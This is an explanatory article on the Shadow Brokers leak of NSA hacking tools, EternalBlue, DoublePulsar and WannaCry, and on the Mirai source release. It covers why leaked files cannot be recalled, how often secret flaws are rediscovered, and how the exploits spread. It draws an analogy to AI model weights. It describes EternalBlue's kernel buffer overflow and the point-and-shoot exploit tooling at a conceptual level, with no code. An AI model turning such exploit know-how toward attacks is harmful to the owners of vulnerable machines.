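# Leaked state hacking tools and released malware source code: why they could not be recalled

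## Exploits, malware and what recalling them would require

The Shadow Brokers are a group, or possibly a single person, whose identity nobody has publicly established. In August 2016 they began to publish hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017 they released the most damaging part of the collection, working tools for breaking into Microsoft Windows computers. Within four weeks somebody had built one of those tools, EternalBlue, into WannaCry, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. The security company Tripwire reported the following week that WannaCry had struck hundreds of thousands of computers in at least 150 countries and locked dozens of British hospitals out of their patient records. The group had published its material unredacted, which put the tools "in the hands of anyone who wants them", according to Schneier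 on Security's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017).

The other release came from the software's own author. Mirai takes over routers, web cameras and video recorders and directs their combined traffic at a target. On 21 September 2016 its operators aimed 623 gigabits per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, about twice the largest attack a victim had publicly disclosed before. Nine days later someone using the name Anna-senpai posted the source code on Hackforums, a forum for hackers, and other people began using it. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked Mirai until the end of February 2017 and found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. This suggests several rival operators, although the researchers could not tie each group to a different operator.

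Nobody recalled either release. In August 2026, almost ten years later, a researcher at the security company Fortinet described a new program that still contains Mirai's attack code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. The reasons neither release was recalled also matter for AI models, because a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained system) are also a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. How hard a recall is depends on what exactly someone would have to undo, and explaining that requires defining a few terms.

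### Vulnerabilities, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a device that lets someone make it do things its owner did not permit. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the exploit is a file the attacker has, while the vulnerability is in every machine that runs the flawed software. A vulnerability can be simple. Mirai got into devices by trying usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs, which worked because manufacturers had shipped the devices with standard passwords that many owners never changed.

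A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines that have it installed. Until the software's maker issues a patch, the vulnerability is a zero-day. Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. Before the patch, EternalBlue had probably exploited it as a zero-day for years. Tripwire's analyst estimated that the Windows tools were three to four years old, based on the software versions they refer to and on the assumption that the published files were the NSA's originals.

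Malware, the wider term, is software meant to harm or misuse the machines it runs on. It may include an exploit to get into those machines. Malware that spreads between machines without anyone's action is a worm. WannaCry was a worm that used each infected computer to look for others with the same flaw. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator controls through a command server, a computer they connect to for instructions. Mirai combined the two, since its bots searched for new victims while they waited for instructions. Its operators used the bots for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines until it fails. The largest DDoS attack of 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). That is roughly fifty times the size of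 the attack that hit Krebs.

Police can attack a botnet through its command server because the server has an address. In March 2026, investigators seized domain names and virtual servers in an operation by the US Justice Department and its foreign partners against four large botnets. Such a seizure can cut the operator off from the infected machines, but it does not recall the program's code, which remains on other people's disks. In 2024, US authorities acted under a court order to disrupt Moobot, one of the Mirai variants examined in *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025). Two years later, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) described an exposed server that held Moobot's source code and records of active attacks.

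### Source code and binaries

Programmers write source code, which is text containing names for the program's parts and often notes on what each part does. A program called a compiler translates that text into a binary, the sequence of instructions that a processor executes. The translation drops the notes, most of the names and much of the visible structure.

Someone with Mirai's source can change the password list or command server by editing readable text and compiling it again. The same source also compiles for different processors, which matters because household devices vary: the three most common processor types accounted for only 74% of the Mirai samples that Antonakakis and colleagues collected. These changes take little skill. Two years after the release, Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* described inexperienced hackers who made minor changes to the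 code, built botnets with it and in some cases rented them out. The source saves more capable people effort too. The developers of Evooo1Bot, which Fortinet's researcher described in 2026, kept Mirai's DDoS component and put their own work into the rest, including encrypted communication with the command server and a module that relays the attacker's traffic through the victim's device.

Keeping the source secret makes all this harder but doesn't prevent it. Reverse engineering, which means working back from a binary's instructions to what the program does, is slow and takes training, but skilled people do it routinely. Before Mirai's source came out, the internet company Akamai worked out from samples how the bots talked to their command servers. From 27 September 2016 it ran a fake bot that had logged some 64,000 of the operators' orders by the end of the following February. Antonakakis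 and colleagues recovered 67 command-server domains and 48 different password lists from about three quarters of their 1,028 samples. Attackers can use these defenders' methods on each other's work and on a government's. Some of Mirai's later operators evidently expected such analysis, because they began to harden their binaries against it.

People can reuse a binary without understanding it completely, since they can put a working component into a new program more or less whole. A Lawfare article on another 2017 outbreak described proliferation in cyberspace as an ordinary sequence in which a third party finds malware, adapts it and adds code, either new or from an open-source project. Source code takes less effort to modify than a binary, so publishing it lets more people make changes, but some people can still modify a published binary.

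### Copies, knowledge and targets

Once such a file is out, containment could target the copies of the file, the knowledge people gain by reading it, or the machines it works against. Recall, strictly defined, means making the file unavailable to everyone who has it or could get it. Even a perfect recall would remove only the copies, so people would keep what they had learned and the machines would remain vulnerable.

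The person who releases malware may want many copies to exist. Anna-senpai gave growing attention from the security industry as the reason for publishing Mirai. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) added that malware authors often release their code when investigators come close, so that they are not the only people who have it if police arrive with search warrants. In the comments on that article, readers asked for a link to the code, and one said they had read it in a browser on a public code-search site.

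States have tried to use export controls to restrict the movement of malware across borders. The Belfer Center's *Countering the Proliferation of Malware* concludes that these controls fail because they ignore the incentives of those who develop and use the software, and that they also discourage legitimate security research. Herr's *Governing Proliferation in Cybersecurity* finds that the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials, is a poor model for malicious software. Inspectors who seize a cargo at sea deprive both the seller and the buyer of it, but someone who sends a file still has a copy.

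Knowledge is even harder to withdraw. Mirai relied on the fact that a great many devices accept a factory password, and a competent programmer who knew this could write a new program without the old one. Few people could memorize EternalBlue, but they can keep notes and write new versions. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, by De Tomas Colatin, records that somebody modified EXTRABACON, a Shadow Brokers exploit for Cisco network equipment, to work on newer versions of Cisco's software. A search for exact copies of the original would miss the modified file.

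Suppressing the knowledge would also probably not make anyone safer, because defenders need it too. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on the released source code to design their measurements of Mirai. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, victims of a cyberweapon must recognise the attack and then find the vulnerability behind it, partly by reverse-engineering the weapon, before they can neutralise it.

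Fixing the vulnerable machines has the advantage that nobody has to find the copies of an exploit. Once an owner installs the right patch, every copy stops working against that machine, including copies nobody knows about and any rewritten version that depends on the same flaw. A routine upgrade that happens to remove the vulnerability has the same effect, as *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out. Herr likewise counts limiting the supply of vulnerabilities among the goals more likely to succeed.

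The difficulty is getting fixes onto every vulnerable device. Microsoft's patch was available two months before WannaCry for every version of Windows that the company then supported, yet the worm still infected hundreds of thousands of machines. Restarting a device cleared Mirai from its memory, but scanning was so constant that another bot could reinfect the device within minutes, experts told KrebsOnSecurity. On some models the maker had written the password into the firmware, where the owner could not feasibly change it. In 2026 researchers saw Evooo1Bot's operators try ten vulnerabilities with catalogue numbers from 2007 to 2025, so presumably it is still worthwhile to look for equipment with a flaw that has been public for nineteen years.

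In March 2026, someone uploaded a version of DarkSword, a set of exploits for iPhones, to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Indian Express' *Your iPhone could be hacked in minutes* reported that Matthias Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of the security company iVerify, thought the files far too easy to repurpose and said "I don't think that can be contained anymore". He seems to be right that the copies could not be contained, but phones could still be protected from them. Apple's iOS 26.3 update had already closed all the vulnerabilities that DarkSword uses, so the leak endangered only people running older versions of the system, reportedly on hundreds of millions of devices.

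### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose that 1,000 people hold one copy each of a leaked file, and that a government with wide legal powers sets out to remove them all. Suppose too that it is extremely good at this, so that its chance of removing any given copy is 0.99. The chance that no copy survives is then 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times:

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

That is about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies survive, which is hardly better for a recall than a thousand, because each holder can copy the file again with almost no effort. Even if only one copy survives, doubling every day produces more than 1,000 copies in ten days.

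In general, with $n$ copies and a chance $p$ of removing each, the chance of a complete recall is $p^n$:

| Chance of removing each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the government had an independent 99% chance of recalling each copy, its chance of recalling all of them would fall to 50% at about 69 copies. With 1,000 copies, it would need a 99.93% chance of recalling each one to have a 50% chance of recalling them all.

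Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the removals are independent, meaning that whether one copy is removed does not affect the chance of removing another. Often they are not independent. If five hosting services hold all 1,000 copies, and each service has a 0.99 chance of removing everything it holds, the chance of complete removal is $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. A recall might look like this in the first minutes after a file goes up, before anyone has downloaded it.

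But concentration helps only if it covers every copy, because the chance of removing all the copies can never exceed the chance of removing the hardest one, however they are connected. Suppose 995 copies stay on the five services and the other five are on private disks, each of which the government has a one-in-ten chance of finding and wiping. If those searches are independent, the chance of a complete recall drops from 0.95 to about 0.00001, which is lower than in the original example with a thousand separate holders.

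The calculation also assumes that somebody knows how many copies exist. In the Shadow Brokers case, even the NSA could not have known. Schneier on Security explains that the agency's investigators could establish which servers the intruders had reached, and therefore what they could have taken, but not what they did take. Most of the published material dated from around 2013, so whoever took it may have held it for about three years before the first release. A hosting company can delete a public upload on request, but the chance of removing that first holder's copy was presumably close to zero throughout, and the chance of recalling the whole collection could be no higher.

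## Why the NSA kept the Windows flaw secret and how its tools got out

The NSA could have limited the damage from a leak by telling Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue. According to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to disclose. Instead, the agency used the exploit for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that it had been stolen. The former employees who gave this account spoke anonymously, and the NSA did not comment. Their account is compatible with Tripwire's estimate of the files' age, since someone could have copied a 2013 version of a tool in use since about 2012.

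In its early years EternalBlue often crashed the computers it attacked, so NSA staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. The agency's hackers therefore needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite. The second added that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable. The NSA kept EternalBlue even though people there had thought about losing control of it.

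### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When EternalBlue was new, the NSA used its own internal procedure to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker. In spring 2014 the White House's National Security Council started the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which also involves other agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. "Equities" are the interests that the government has to weigh. The agencies decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw, so that it can issue a patch, or to keep the flaw secret and use it.

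Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions officials consider. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), lists nine of them. Several concern the danger of leaving the flaw open, such as how widely Americans and their critical infrastructure depend on the software, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. Others concern the value of secrecy, such as how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then report it. In slides for a talk of the same name, Ablon (2017) adds commercial interests and partnerships with other countries to the defensive and intelligence interests at stake.

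There would have been strong reasons both to keep the flaw behind EternalBlue secret and to disclose it. Windows runs on a great many computers, which gives an exploit for it many possible targets but also makes its loss more dangerous. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, made this point about widely used software in general and called the decision a balancing act. Daniel's nine questions include how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, but not how likely someone is to steal the exploit.

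It is not publicly known whether the agencies reviewed EternalBlue between 2014 and the first leak. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was Leaked* (2017) infers that the NSA used the review process only once it could no longer prevent the flaw's release. This is a guess from the timing, but it fits what a former senior official told the Washington Post. The official said that the intelligence value of the stolen exploits had already degraded when the Shadow Brokers made their first release in August 2016, so the administration decided that the NSA should alert the affected companies. By then, the agency had much less to lose by reporting the flaws.

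The general argument for keeping some flaws secret is that an intelligence agency can't do its job without them. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, the agency's director from 2005 to 2014, said that it told companies about roughly 90% of the flaws it discovered. That figure is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining 10% presumably include the most useful flaws, and a flaw that lets a spy into many important computers is also very useful to a criminal.

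In May 2017, two days after WannaCry began to spread, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the government for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison is apt in that the government had lost control of something dangerous. But the military cannot ask the manufacturer to disable a stolen missile, while the NSA could at any time have told Microsoft how to make EternalBlue useless against updated computers, which makes the agency's conduct look worse.

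The Conversation argued that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update and many more would have been protected. This seems right. WannaCry spread through machines whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch, and over five years many of them would have updated or replaced their computers. But the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence that its staff considered exceptional, and outsiders cannot judge its value.

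### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret leaves a government's own citizens exposed and gives little lasting advantage if rivals are likely to find it too. Secrecy does less harm when they are unlikely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how likely such rediscovery is.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records from a private group, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity, that finds flaws and writes exploits. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is probably a better stand-in for the NSA's than a public list of bugs. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. For each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated what share of the collection outsiders had discovered and disclosed by the end of the year, then removed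 those exploits before calculating the next year's share. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. When they treated the 14 years as a single period, the share was about 40%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked at serious flaws reported to the developers of four programs: the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library of encryption code. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party had also reported it. In practice this means a second report before the patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

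Herr and Schneier's July 2017 estimate of the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered within a year was higher than their final one. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported it as 15% to 20%, and Naked Security reported that the dataset contained more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. Later that month, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged that many of the Chrome duplicates were not rediscoveries. Google's automated testing software had generated some of them, and others were repeated reports from the same person.

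After the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, 340 of the 2,679 flaws (12.7%) still counted as rediscoveries. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates, and the project's records do not even show that two parties independently found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw.

They also withdrew a second claim. In July, Herr and colleagues had suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They got this figure by applying their rediscovery rates to another group's estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. Herr and Schneier conceded that this was at best a thought experiment, since nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the agency keeps.

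Suppose that the chance of rediscovery is the same every year, and call it $r$. The chance that somebody finds the flaw within five years, roughly the time that the NSA kept EternalBlue, is then

$$1-(1-r)^5$$

| Source of the yearly rate | Yearly rate | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% | 25% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | 12.7% | 49% |
| Herr and colleagues, July version, low end | 15% | 56% |
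| Herr and colleagues, July version, high end | 20% | 67% |

An official in 2012 would have put the chance of somebody else finding the flaw by 2017 at one in four using the RAND rate, or about one in two using the revised rate from *Taking Stock*.

This probably overstates the disagreement, because Ablon and Bogart also analysed their data in a way that gives a much higher rate. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, they estimated how long a flaw typically survives before outsiders discover and disclose it, using a method that allows for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. The median was 5.07 years (with a 95% confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55), so about half of the flaws had become public by year five, not a quarter. Their model with a constant rate gives an average life of 6.9 years, which works out at about 13.5% a year:

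$$1-e^{-1/6.9}\approx 0.135$$

That is very close to the revised figure from *Taking Stock*, partly by coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. The 5.7% is probably too low for a five-year calculation. It is the median of yearly shares that varied widely (standard deviation 6.79 percentage points), so a few years when many flaws became public barely affect it. The yearly count also seems to have included exploits whose status the researchers could not determine, which the survival analysis left out.

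Some of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of flaws each study covered. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws they could build exploits for, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who search for bugs to report. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that somebody reported, whether or not it was easy to exploit. They also counted cases where Google's testing software and an outsider had found the same flaw, reasoning that an attacker could use similar software.

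It is less clear that the *Taking Stock* figure can be projected over several years. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after more than six months. If this is because easy flaws get found quickly, a flaw that has survived its first year is less likely than average to be rediscovered, and 49% is too high. But the counting mostly stopped when the developer issued a patch, so the data leave out people who would have found the flaw later if it had stayed open, which could make 49% too low. Herr and colleagues thought their figures were probably underestimates overall.

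Both studies also miss rivals who find a flaw and keep it secret, the case that should worry a government most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a related criticism of the RAND study, which measured how often flaws become public when that was not quite what critics of the government were asking. Ablon and Bogart wanted data on what hostile states hold but couldn't get any, so they used public discoveries as a substitute and described the assumption behind this as weak.

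The Shadow Brokers' release allows a very rough check on how often others rediscover such flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, it contained five serious vulnerabilities, one of which had already been found in use by somebody else and patched. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

People drew different policy conclusions from these numbers. Before the revision, Herr told CyberScoop that with a rate as high as his, agencies should keep fewer flaws or scrutinise them more aggressively. Lawfare wrote that prompt disclosure would have relatively little benefit if the RAND figures matched the experience of intelligence agencies. Ablon and Bogart noted that a low rate could mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that software contains so many that two searchers rarely find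 the same one. In the second case, reporting one flaw gives the public only modest protection because an attacker can find another. They also gave the opposing argument, that the consequences of an adversary finding the same flaw could be severe enough to justify disclosure even if the chance is small.

### The risk of theft

None of these rates includes the chance that somebody steals the exploit, which is how the public came to have EternalBlue. Herr and colleagues mention theft as a separate route by which such tools spread, and they cite the Shadow Brokers as the example. Suppose, purely for illustration, that thieves had a 5% chance each year of getting into the NSA's collection. Using the lower RAND rate for rediscovery, the chance that an outsider would have the flaw within five years rises from 25% to 42%:

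$$1-(0.943\times 0.95)^5\approx 0.42$$

Theft is also worse than rediscovery. At RAND's rate, an agency with 100 secret flaws would lose five or six a year to rediscovery, while a thief who copied the collection would have all 100 at once. The thief would also have working exploits. Someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to write one, which took BUSBY's specialists a median of 22 days and which most criminals could not do. The Post made the same point about the Shadow Brokers, who released finished exploits that even a novice could use.

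The NSA had reason to think theft was likely. The contractor Edward Snowden had taken a huge number of secret documents in 2013, and the agency later lost its hacking tools as well. Alexander, the director at the time of Snowden's leak, told the Post that the government had "got to do better" at protecting such tools. His successor, Admiral Michael Rogers, told President Obama that he considered himself accountable for the later breach. An agency that keeps a flaw for five years is partly betting that it can keep a secret that long, but the questions Daniel published for officials did not include how likely that was.

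### Five releases in eight months

In their first post, on 13 August 2016, the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of tools from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a hacking operation widely suspected of being part of the NSA. The post linked to encrypted files and explained how to open some of them as a free sample. The rest were reserved for the winning bidder. The sample contained exploits for firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a private network and the internet. One of these exploits was EXTRABACON, which targeted Cisco firewalls. EternalBlue was not in the sample.

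On 31 October 2016 the group published a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into and the names of seven tools it had supposedly used. The release embarrassed the NSA and helped people check whether they had been victims, but it did not give attackers a new way to break into systems. In January 2017 the group posted a farewell message and more Windows files, again without EternalBlue.

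The Shadow Brokers returned on 8 April and released the password to encrypted files they had posted the year before, so anyone who had kept a copy could now open them. The group said it was acting partly in response to President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield. On 14 April it published the Windows collection, which included EternalBlue, several related exploits and the software for running them.

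Because the group published in stages, Microsoft had time to repair the flaw. The NSA learned from the group's first post, in August 2016, that somebody outside had its tools, eight months before the Windows exploits came out. The agency has not said when it warned Microsoft, but it must have done so between that summer and 14 March 2017, when Microsoft issued the patch. If the group had put everything online on the first day, Microsoft would probably have had no patch ready, and every computer with the affected versions of Windows would have been open to attack until Microsoft wrote one.

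The NSA deserves little credit for this delay. To auction files, a seller more or less has to release a sample to prove they are genuine and hold back the rest. It is unclear whether the group seriously expected to sell anything, but it acted as if it did for long enough to help Microsoft. Critics who spoke to the Post also asked what would have happened if the leak had come in 2014, before the US government had begun to upgrade its own computers. The US military had since replaced much of its especially vulnerable software, and WannaCry mostly spared US systems.

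Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure process had worked, since the NSA identified a risk and Microsoft issued a patch. In his view, the failure was that no senior official told the public how serious this flaw was. A public warning about one patch also tells attackers which flaw to study. But the Shadow Brokers, at least, presumably already had the exploit by then, so a warning would probably have helped defenders more than it helped attackers.

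### Who took the tools

Harold Martin is the only person known to have been convicted of a crime in connection with this material, but his conviction does not establish that he was the source. Martin, a Booz Allen Hamilton contractor, worked in a support role with Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, from 2012 to 2015. Prosecutors accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of data. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to retaining national defence information and received a nine-year prison sentence.

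Former officials told the Post that the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to ones that Martin had taken. That makes him a plausible source, perhaps without his knowledge, if somebody copied the files from him. But the tools would also match if somebody else had copied the same files from the NSA, since Martin had allegedly taken almost the entire library of hacking tools and nearly anything that leaked would match his copy. He was probably not writing the group's messages, or at least not alone. The Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody, and they signed their posts cryptographically, which required the group's secret key.

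The group also had information about the NSA's staff. In April 2017, after the security expert Jake Williams wrote about the group on his company's blog, it replied angrily on Twitter and called him a former member of Tailored Access Operations. *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that this was correct and that Williams had never disclosed it publicly. The writer James Bamford and the security researcher Matt Suiche had already speculated that an insider stole the tools. The group's knowledge of Williams's past fits that theory, but a foreign intelligence service that had studied the NSA's hackers might also have known where he had worked.

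Many people suspected Russia from the start. In August 2016 Snowden wrote that conventional wisdom pointed to Russian responsibility, and he read the release as a warning that somebody could prove which attacks the United States had carried out. American officials were then considering how to respond to the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the New York Times interpreted the leak as a threat to release more if the United States retaliated. This would explain why the group gave away such valuable tools, but the argument rests on motive and timing, and no technical evidence for it is public. WannaCry also infected Russian computers, including some at the Interior Ministry, although whoever released the tools in April may not have foreseen the worm. President Putin denied any Russian involvement in WannaCry and blamed US intelligence agencies as the original source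 of the code.

In 2019 Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said he didn't know whether anyone but the Russians knew who was responsible, or even whether it was the Russians. The US government does not appear to have published a finding since then, and nothing that came out in 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled the question.

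## How EternalBlue worked and who took it up first

EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that handles Server Message Block (SMB), the set of rules for the messages computers on a network exchange to share files and printers. It sent messages that broke these rules in ways Windows did not properly check. Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018), in *EternalBlue*, traced this to three programming errors, which the exploit used together.

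The central error occurred when Windows converted lists in SMB messages from a format used by OS/2, a 1980s operating system, to a newer one. If a list was malformed in a particular way, Windows miscalculated its size, set aside too little memory for the converted version, and wrote the excess over adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The exploit prepared the computer's memory so that the overwritten part was likely to contain information Windows used to decide what code to run next, and when it did, Windows ran the attacker's code.

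All this took place in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else on the machine, so an attacker who could run code there had complete control. But an overflow in the kernel can also crash the computer if it damages the wrong piece of memory, which is probably why the early versions gave NSA staff so many blue screens. The agency evidently fixed most of the problem, because Kulkarni and colleagues rated the leaked exploit's chances of success as very high.

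EternalBlue suited a worm because it required no password and no action by the victim, such as opening an attachment. It also gave control of the kernel, which was more than enough to install a copy of the worm and start it scanning for the next machine.

Many computers have file sharing switched on by default, so there were plenty of machines to find. In April 2017 the security company Below0Day scanned the internet and found about 5.5 million machines that accepted connections on the channel SMB uses. That is roughly one in 780 of the internet's 4.3 billion standard addresses, so a program trying ten random addresses a second would reach one about every 80 seconds. Some of these machines had the patch, but a scan from outside also misses many Windows computers in office networks that can reach each other.

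Flaws like this are rare. The closest precedent was a Windows flaw that the Conficker worm had used since 2008. A writer at the security company Rapid7 (2017) had said for several years that there would never be another like it, and admitted that he had been wrong.

### DoublePulsar and Fuzzbunch

Once EternalBlue had got the attacker into a machine, it normally installed DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return and give the machine commands). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said in Threatpost's *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* that DoublePulsar could only confirm it was present, load other software in two ways or uninstall itself. It used the channel SMB had already opened, so an administrator looking for unfamiliar connections might well have missed it.

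DoublePulsar existed only in the computer's memory, so a restart erased it. An attacker who wanted to keep control of the machine had to install something that would survive a restart. Anyone else who knew how to communicate with DoublePulsar could also use the machine, unless the intruder gave the backdoor a command that locked others out.

The Shadow Brokers had also published Fuzzbunch, the program for operating these tools. Kulkarni and colleagues counted 30 exploits, 12 of them for Windows, and seven other tools in the April release. In Fuzzbunch, the operator chose an exploit from a list and filled in details such as the target's address. According to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), a companion tool called SMBTouch could check beforehand which vulnerabilities the target had.

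Someone could therefore use EternalBlue without knowing what a buffer overflow was. Jake Williams, the former NSA hacker whom the Shadow Brokers had exposed, told Threatpost that some of the exploits were "point-and-shoot". People soon posted written guides and videos. Recorded Future reported that when a member of a Russian-language forum asked which exploit to use on a possible victim, others recommended EternalBlue.

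### Counting the infected machines

Luke Jennings of the security company Countercept wrote a script that sent a computer a particular SMB message and checked for DoublePulsar's distinctive reply. Researchers listed the machines on the internet that accepted SMB connections, then ran the script on each. The scans counted machines on which the backdoor was active at that moment. They missed machines restarted since the break-in and any that a firewall hid from the internet.

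Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) describes two such scans. The Register (2017) reported early counts by Tentler and the security researcher Robert Graham. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* compared later counts, including those of the Swiss company BinaryEdge.

| Date in April 2017 | Who counted | Machines with DoublePulsar |
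|---|---|---|
| 18 | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 | Tentler, preliminary | 15,196 |
| By 21 | Graham | About 41,000 |
| 21 | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 23 | Tentler | About 143,000 |
| 24 | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |

About two weeks after the leak, the total had passed 200,000, according to German press reports cited in Mimikama's *An unknown hacker group is said to have compromised hundreds of thousands*. Qualys' *Doublepulsar backdoor spreading rapidly in the wild* cited a figure of more than 300,000. Check Point Research put it at more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry, but didn't explain how they were counted. If that figure is a cumulative count of infections over several weeks, it isn't comparable with the scans.

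Microsoft told Ars Technica on 21 April that it doubted the accuracy of the reports and was investigating. When SC Media asked three days later, the company said only that customers with up-to-date software were protected. Others wondered whether the script was flagging clean machines as infected. Help Net Security's *Tens of thousands Windows systems implanted with NSA’s DoublePulsar* reported that Tentler rejected this. The article suggested that the counts varied so much because restarts kept removing the backdoor.

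Restarts probably can't explain why BinaryEdge found almost twice as many infections as Below0Day on the same day. More likely, the two companies reached different sets of machines. Both used Countercept's script, so any false positives would have affected both counts, and finding large numbers twice doesn't show that the script was accurate.

The growth in the counts is better evidence of infection. Between 18 and 21 April, Below0Day's count rose by 85% even though it tested fewer machines (5.2 million, down from 5.5 million), so false positives should have stayed about level or fallen slightly. BinaryEdge's count rose by 72% over the next three days. Check Point's filters, which detect attack traffic and don't depend on the script, recorded a first large wave of attacks beginning on 21 April. So somebody was very probably infecting tens of thousands of machines within days of the leak,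 although the true total could be well above or below 200,000.

The percentages quoted at the time are harder to compare. Tentler estimated that close to 3% of machines with the SMB channel open were infected. A newer scan suggested 25%, but that was a share of vulnerable machines only, so infections had not necessarily risen eightfold.

Check Point said it was unknown whether one attacker or several had installed all these backdoors. Whoever did it could have used the NSA's exploit and backdoor unchanged, adding only a way to run them against a long list of addresses. That takes some programming ability, but far less than writing the exploit.

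### Criminals who used the leaked tools, or said they did

The developer of AES-NI was one of the first criminals to say he was using EternalBlue, but he may never have used it. AES-NI was ransomware, like WannaCry, and had been around since at least February 2017. After the leak, he released an "NSA Exploit Edition" and said it broke into computers with EternalBlue and another leaked exploit, EsteemAudit. According to Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild*, his only proof was a screenshot that showed him using the leaked tools to scan a server for weaknesses.

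Security researchers thought he had more likely got in through Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, on poorly protected servers. CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers latest leak a gold mine for both criminals and researchers* noted that several victims were running old, unpatched or unsupported Windows servers. This fits his story, but such servers often have other weaknesses too. He may have added only the name, perhaps to frighten victims into paying.

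Adylkuzz was a clearer case, and it began before WannaCry. It installed a cryptocurrency miner, software that runs calculations on the victim's computer to earn digital money for somebody else. The security company Proofpoint believed it had been active since at least 2 May and perhaps since 24 April, according to *Another large-scale cyberattack underway* (2017), an AFP report. Nobody noticed it immediately because it was stealthy. A miner earns more the longer it runs, so its operator has good reason to hide it.

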